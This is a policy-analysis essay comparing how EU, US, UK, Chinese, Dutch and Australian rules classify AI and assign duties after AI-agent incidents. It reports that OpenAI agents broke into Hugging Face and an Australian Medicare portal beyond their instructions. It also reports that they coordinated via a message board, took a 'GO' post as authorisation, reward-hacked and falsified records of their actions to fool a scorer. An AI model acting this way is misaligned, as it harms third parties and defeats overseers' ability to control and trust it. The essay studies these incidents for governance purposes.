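OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alarm, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Without that alarm, Hugging Face could have met every reporting duty and still been searching for a human attacker.

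Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that carried out the same breach would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and might have faced indictments or sanctions. But that law punishes intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. Senator Nicolaï's questions to the Dutch government also concerned a danger with no hostile actor behind it.

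### Containing the agents and reporting what they did

The agent frame describes the event better than the other two. As delegates, the agents went beyond their instructions, because OpenAI had told them to hack a test program, not Hugging Face. Some noted this in their written reasoning. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

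In the goal sense, OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, which had reinforced it.

The law made much less use of this description. California's SB 53 came closest to requiring OpenAI to contain its agents. It obliges the company to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, even for models it uses only internally. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the state's attorney general has announced an investigation.

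OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under SB 53. On 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody had been injured, so the incident could be reportable only as deception of the developer, and only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

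KQED reads the law as excluding tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, as excluding only tests designed to provoke the deception. Their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

When they wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records examined. This strengthens the case for deception, but the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The catastrophic-risk condition is still the hardest to meet. Snow gave his assessment sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published this evidence.

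If the agents' unauthorised behaviour had been enough to trigger a report, California might have received one before the attack. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access around 26 May. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if state officials had done nothing with it, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide how serious the behaviour was. In fact, the leaders who handled the July repair did not grasp the message board's significance.

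TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies a similar gap in the EU, where there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that causes no concrete harm. OpenAI reported the wiki incident, a separate case involving its agents, but nobody has explained which duty it was fulfilling.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report loss of control even when it harms nobody, along with other unexpected behaviour and security failures that would change officials' understanding of the risks. They would allow more time for most reports so that staff can deal with the incident first. They also want officials to have powers to investigate, because reports currently need to contain little more than a date and a short summary. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen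 SB 53.

The table separates this proposal from the rules in force in July 2026.

| Rule | Duty-holder | Trigger | Deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force:** EU AI Act and Code of Practice (product) | Provider | A serious incident involving a model on the EU market | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably excludes the research model |
| **In force:** data breach laws (infrastructure) | Hacked company | Exposure of protected data | Varies | No duty for the developer whose agents attacked |
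| **In force:** California's SB 53 (closest to agent) | Developer | Specified harm, or deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | Escapes without such harm or deception |
| **Proposed:** Arnold and Llerena | Developer | Loss of control or other revealing failures, even without harm | Flexible, faster for the most severe cases | Not law |

### Was it an ordinary security failure?

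Without the agent frame, the break-in can be explained as a company running dangerous software in a poorly isolated test environment, failing to act on warnings and letting the software damage someone else's property. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. OpenAI also had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

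On this view, the law needs a duty to secure hazardous research but does not need a theory of what an agent wants, just as an inspector can require a laboratory to lock up a virus. California's emergency office also treats the event as a matter of cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The main reply is that an AI agent, unlike a virus, can search for weaknesses in its containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction offers some support, since it suggests that the danger depends heavily on how a model behaves, not only on how well its developer secures the surrounding systems. But the instructions and software that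 produced the reduction are safeguards too, and a careful security team might have insisted on them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers, including companies other than OpenAI, acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Carelessness at OpenAI can't explain all of these, although the list does not show how common such behaviour is.

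The security explanation is probably right about how OpenAI could have prevented this attack. It is less useful for deciding what a company should have to disclose. A conventional security report would list the weaknesses Hugging Face needs to repair. Other developers also need to know that an agent with an impossible task may break into someone else's systems to cheat, because they may be giving their own agents impossible tasks without realising it. METR therefore wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

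### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident in Australia is harder to dismiss as a hacking test gone wrong, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

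OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws, and staff first saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The three classifications again leave gaps. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology, says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so no sale had triggered product rules. Services Australia, which operated the portal, could not report a breach it had not noticed. One reporting duty in Australia's 2024 cyber security legislation gives businesses 72 hours to report paying a ransom, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, but the agent had not demanded one. Treating the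 system as an agent would have drawn attention to its unauthorised behaviour, but Australia had no general requirement for developers to report such behaviour.

The prime minister's department (PM&C) reached a similar conclusion in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, and that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind. It recommended considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.

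In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The offence would not require a sale or proof that someone intended the attack. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

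A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have known by mid-August instead of September. But OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and recorded it up to 54 days after it happened. A law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run to shorten that period.

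## Comparing the cases: does the classification decide what is governed?

An agent had already broken into a public portal when Australia's government announced plans to penalise companies that are slow to report incidents. Officials elsewhere had named this kind of danger for years, often without requiring anyone to prevent it. If their classifications of AI caused that omission, governments that classify AI in the same way would make the same omission. The table below shows in bold each text that names loss of control, or one form of it, but gives nobody a legal duty to deal with it.

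| Text | What AI is | Duty-holder | Trigger | Harms | Instrument | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Product with an intended purpose | Mainly the provider | Sale or use for a high-risk purpose, from December 2027 | Health, safety, rights | Standards, CE mark, fines | Not named, but a stop button covers part of it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model with high-impact capabilities | Provider | Such a model on the EU market | Large-scale harms | Code of Practice, evaluations, fines | Named, with a duty |
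| Dutch cabinet vision, 2026 | Technology that changes the economy and national security | Mostly the government | Its own planning dates | Dependence, cyberattacks, disinformation | Investment, partnerships | **Passive form named, no duty** |
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Model with dangerous capabilities | Developer | Training, or planning to train | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Mandatory reports | Named, with a duty to report |
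| US Action Plan, 2025 | Technology to build before rivals do | Federal agencies | None for developers | Falling behind, misuse | Permits, subsidies, export controls | Not named |
| US order, June 2026 | Model with hacking skills | Federal agencies | Designation, then a planned release | Cyberattacks | Voluntary tests | Not named |
| US product liability | Product | Maker | Injury | Injury, property damage | Damages | Not named |
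| California, New York and Illinois laws | Model trained with over 10^26 operations | Developer | Training, release, internal use or an incident | Mass casualties, very costly damage | Published frameworks, reports, fines | Named, with a duty |
| UK cyber security bill | Source of risk to essential services | Operators and IT suppliers | Providing a service, or an incident | Disruption | Security duties, reports, fines | Would cover part of it, but not yet law |
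| UK four guardrails, 2026 | Systems that may escape control | Developers and governments, if they agree | Not settled | Loss of control, misuse | Proposed compact | **Named, no duty** |
| China's generative AI measures | Online information service | Service provider | Offering it to the public | Banned content, discrimination | Registration, assessments | Not named |
| China's safety framework 3.0 | Information technology, tool, extension of human intelligence | Developers, providers and users, as advice | None in law | Flaws, misuse, social disruption | Guidance | **Named, no duty** |
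| China's agent guidelines, 2026 | System that acts with autonomy | Mainly developers, as advice | Developing or running an agent | Attacks, flaws | Official guidance | **Named, no duty** |

Other official texts also name the danger without creating a duty:

- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, although the Act's articles do impose duties
- the Dutch security services' analysis of 2024 and the state secretary's answers about agents in April 2026
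- the American notice on agents of January 2026, which names misaligned objectives
- the British AI Security Institute's report of December 2025, the minister's statement of October 2026 and the institute directors' letter that November
- versions 1.0 and 2.0 of China's safety framework, and Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

### When duties begin

The classification seems to matter most for when duties begin. The EU regulates AI as a product and China regulates it as an online information service. Despite their very different political systems, both sets of rules take effect when a company supplies a system to others, so both may miss a model that escapes during testing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite an MIT mapping project that found a similar pattern more widely, with regulators concentrating on the deployment, operation and monitoring of AI, after developers have made the main design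 choices.

The best comparison is between the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law. Both use computing power to identify the most capable models and both name loss of control as a risk, but only California's duties clearly extend to models that a company uses only internally. Since the two laws are otherwise so similar in the risk and models they target, this difference probably comes from the EU's reliance on product law. But European lawmakers also wanted to protect research, and might have exempted laboratories however they classified AI.

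The classification is a poorer guide to which harms a text covers. The EU added loss of control to a product law, and Chinese experts listed refusal to shut down as a flaw in information technology, both without having to reclassify AI first.

The infrastructure frame seems to fit the hypothesis better, but part of its apparent effect comes from the type of document. The Dutch vision, the American and British action plans and China's plan to spread AI through its economy all give most of the work to the state, and none makes a developer responsible for keeping a model under control. These governments differ greatly in their politics, as the hypothesis requires. But all four texts are strategies, which rarely impose duties on companies, whatever they call AI. Britain's regulations on essential services also treat computer systems as infrastructure, but they are law, and they already oblige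 a water company to take precautions that would restrain a misbehaving AI agent.

### What larger samples show

A dozen or so texts from five jurisdictions are too few to settle the question, so it helps to look at studies that compare more documents.

Many policy documents do not classify AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, examined 40 English-language documents that governments, companies and other organisations had published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions the team found, 57 percent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. AI researchers preferred definitions based on solving problems or achieving goals. In a first survey of 98 researchers, only 18 wrote a definition, and 72 percent of those definitions were of this type. That sample is tiny, but in a second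 survey, where 86 researchers chose between ready-made definitions, 65 percent also preferred this type.

Krafft and colleagues worry that human-like definitions lead policymakers to concentrate on hypothetical future machines and neglect systems already in use, but they did not check whether documents with such definitions covered present harms less. They recommended an OECD definition partly because it describes AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives". That wording leaves out goals that nobody set, but Biden's 2023 executive order used it too and still named the evasion of human control as a danger. A narrow definition evidently doesn't stop officials from covering a danger they already have in mind.

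A single document can also contain several frames. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied 49 documents from the EU, the United States and international bodies, published from 2016 to 2018. Six team members coded passages by hand and regularly compared their results. In these documents the problem was often that a few large companies dominated AI, and the remedy was a more active state and more public participation. The state was supposed to both promote AI and protect people from it. Problem and remedy fitted together much as one would expect from Entman's definition of a frame. But the documents contained little about how to stop powerful companies from capturing the process, so a government can describe corporate power as the problem and still leave companies in charge of the solution.

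National AI strategies also don't group the way commentators expect. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and data, and sorted them into four clusters. The United States shared a cluster with Britain, but also with Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Sweden. China was grouped with India and Japan. France and Germany were in one cluster, Italy and Denmark in another, and Finland in a third.

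EU members are scattered across Antoine and Chalmers's map because their strategies emphasise different things, yet the same AI Act binds them all and sets the same main duties for AI companies. A strategy's language is therefore a poor guide to a country's binding rules, at least within the EU. Antoine and Chalmers add that a country's position depends on which document represents it. They used the American Action Plan of 2025, and say that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on the map.

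The African study comes closest to testing directly whether policies with the same frame omit the same risks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, as well as national strategies or frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised development, but attention to safety varied far more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in Nigeria and Morocco and low in six other countries, including Egypt and Senegal. Strategies that shared a frame therefore differed widely in their concern about bias, disinformation and privacy.

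The texts were more alike on longer-term dangers. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion in any of them of concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable systems. This fits the idea that a development frame hides such dangers. But these countries mostly use advanced models that others build, so their governments may also think they can do little about how a model behaves.

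### What coding a text can and cannot show

Coding can show that a description and a concern tend to appear together, and whether they change over time, but not which produced the other or whether something else produced both. For example, a finance ministry might both call AI infrastructure and ignore misalignment in its strategy because its staff are economists.

Governments also copy one another, so the 56 strategies are not independent observations. Ulnicane and colleagues note that several documents openly draw on other countries' policies. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) examines Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore to help the Netherlands prepare its own strategy. If two governments use the same words and leave the same gap, one may have copied the other.

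A text also does not show what officials do with it. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), Azin and Zandhessami report that ethical aims often lack matching regulation, which agrees with the bold entries in the table. But they give their sample only as "15-20" strategies, so their finding is weak evidence by itself.

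Earlier drafts and explanatory notes are better evidence of cause, because they can show what officials knew and considered before settling on a rule. For example, the notes to the Dutch intelligence bill suggest that its drafters knew AI was becoming more important when they kept a definition based on people and organisations.

### Rival explanations

A government that hopes to profit from AI has an economic reason to call it infrastructure and leave developers alone. Chatham House describes how the Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, goes together with efforts to limit China's competitiveness. Economic interest also helps explain why poorer countries put development first. Iluobe and Selvan discuss the view that safety is a luxury that can wait until people have electricity and health care, and reply that disinformation and lost jobs are already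 affecting African countries. But economic interest alone doesn't explain why California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, was the first American state to regulate frontier developers.

*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic interest misses a deeper cause of the differences between the United States, China and the EU, which is the stories told in each place about the people's identity and what government should do for technology. But such stories change slowly, and the American government dropped its reporting duties in a single day in January 2025, after only fifteen months. California and the White House also disagree about regulation despite sharing a national history. National stories may explain styles of argument that last for decades, but they don't explain such short-lived policies well.

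Officials tend to use the laws they already have. The EU had powers over its internal market, China's internet regulator over online content, and Biden had the Defense Production Act of 1950. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public availability. In the same month, Trump signed an order that left developers free to refuse government tests. Alan Rozenshtein, a senior editor at Lawfare, argued that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for frontier models and raise serious due process problems.

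Of the five explanations, this one best accounts for who has to act and when. It is also hard to separate from classification, because an export law can apply to a model only if officials treat the model, or access to it, as something that crosses a border. An official who wants to act looks for a legal power and then has to describe AI as something that power covers, so classification is part of the process even if it comes last.

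A new president is clearly the simplest explanation for the lost duties in the US, and The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* calls the American plan of July 2025 a "sharp pivot" from Biden's approach. But the change of president can't explain why the new president's officials returned to testing dangerous capabilities a year later. In China, warnings about control became more detailed from 2024 to 2026 under the same leader, while Britain's testing institute survived two changes of prime minister and a new governing party.

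Growth in AI capabilities probably explains much of why so many governments became worried at about the same time. ChatGPT preceded the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and autonomous agents preceded the guidelines and questions of 2026. But most of these governments had access to the same models and still gave the duties to different people. American federal attention to loss of control also fell in 2025, while models were improving.

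**Incidents.** According to Fortune (2026), some security experts had thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a real accident comparable to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Britain and Australia partly support this view. Ministers in both countries took up new reporting rules for AI only after the break-ins of 2026, although Britain also had a new prime minister by then.

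Ministers had been warned before that. In April and June 2025 a policy institute ran exercises in which participants responded to a simulated loss of control at an AI laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do. Incidents seem to turn such warnings into plans faster than argument does. But they don't determine what the plans contain, since Australia responded with a proposed regulator and Washington with a voluntary accord. Lawmakers in the EU and California had already given developers duties concerning loss of control before any of these break-ins.

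### Which came first

In both the EU and the Netherlands the classification came first, and lawmakers or ministers later turned to other dangers without changing it.

The sequence was reversed in the United States in 2025, when Trump revoked the duties six months before his officials published their account of AI as something to build.

Boine describes a case where the frame may have come before the policy. China published its development plan in July 2017, two months after a Google program beat the world's best player of Go, a board game with great cultural prestige in China. Commentators called the defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Boine points out that China's plan mentioned neither the United States nor the Cold War, and that Canada had published a strategy with ambitions of leadership four months earlier. American officials nonetheless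 reacted to the Chinese plan as a move in a contest between great powers, and export controls and chip subsidies came to seem natural. This story of a contest may well have made those policies easier to win support for. But American officials had reasons to fear China more than Canada even without the Sputnik analogy, and reliance on chips from Taiwan was a real weakness. Boine shows that the story was present at each stage, but not that the policies would have been different without it.

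Governments therefore sometimes pick a frame to suit a policy they have already chosen. That frame can still have effects later, when new officials inherit the law and have to fit an unexpected event into its categories, as happened in the EU with OpenAI's unreleased research model.

### Does talk of agents mislead policymakers?

A separate dispute is over which description governments should use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, which it finds in both hopeful and fearful visions of the future. The argument depends on two premises, that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for familiar kinds of policy to work and that staying in control requires neither drastic intervention nor a technical breakthrough. If both premises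 are true, officials who plan for AI rebelling against people are wasting effort they could spend on ordinary safeguards.

Milton Mueller takes a related position in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller denies that machines acquire aims of their own or that intelligence alone would give them power over the world. On this view, governments should regulate particular uses of AI and stop preparing for AGI, because it will not exist.

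The Hugging Face breach gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, since OpenAI itself estimated that monitoring, an ordinary safeguard, could have alerted staff in time. Mueller could add that the agents were only trying to satisfy a scorer, not to gain power, so the fault lay in how OpenAI had trained and tested them. That is a fair description of the cause, but it does little to help a company whose servers the agents attacked.

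The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warn that nobody yet knows how to make models reliably do what their developers intend, which makes the second premise look weaker. Ordinary safeguards can contain a model that misbehaves, but only if someone notices in time, and in the Australian case nobody did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that governance and technical work on alignment are urgent, and suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That suspicion may be correct, but it would not show that the essay is wrong.

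### The case for treating a breach as an infrastructure accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) defends the infrastructure frame with a historical comparison. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in its code made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. System administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence. Five weeks later, a response team with four part-time workers was announced at Carnegie Mellon University. A wider network of such teams took more than fifteen years to build.

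The argument builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that complex systems will sometimes fail however well people manage them. When an accident does little damage and has a traceable cause, defenders can learn from it what to prepare for. On this view, governments should build teams that can respond quickly to escaped agents, and should hesitate to ban whole categories of experiments. Hugging Face's experience supports the first recommendation, since the company did not know for days whose agents had attacked it.

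The second recommendation is less well supported. Perrow himself thought some technologies might be too dangerous to keep, and wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning them. Learning from accidents also works only if the early ones are small. The 2026 breach was small enough to learn from, partly by luck.

The infrastructure frame does draw attention to a danger that a focus on misaligned agents would miss, which is that a rule meant to prevent misuse can leave the victim of an attack dependent on a foreign supplier. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. The American government had made the two companies limit their models' hacking skills as a condition of release.

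### Does talk of products hide misalignment?

Critics of the product and infrastructure frames point out that training can give a model a tendency that nobody intended, and that this tendency can cause harm before any sale and without any user's instruction. Rules about intended uses, buyers and outages will then fail to cover the harm. The Hugging Face breach fits these premises well, since product law barely applied to it.

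But the main reason the law did not apply was the date at which its duties start. A product law could require a developer to secure and monitor a model from the beginning of training, much as rules for fireworks factories protect the neighbours before any fireworks are sold. Such a law would cover much of misalignment without describing AI as an agent. Its drafters would still have to think of tests for unintended goals, and they may be less likely to do so if they think of AI failures as ordinary product defects.

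Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a bigger change. They would treat certain advanced systems as actors in society, though they do not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. They argue that some AI systems already make important decisions, coordinate activity on a large scale and shape what people can choose, but that existing law assumes a human decision-maker behind every such act. They conclude that AI needs checks and balances like those that limit governments and companies.

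The agents used their message board to coordinate without a human organiser, but in other respects the breach doesn't fit this theory well. The agents held no lasting position in society, and investigators could identify one company that had trained them, run them and missed the warnings. The theory fits better where many firms' systems jointly set prices or decide who gets a loan, and no single company controls the result. Even there, a legislature would have to define which systems count as actors, and every developer would have a reason to blame its system instead of itself.
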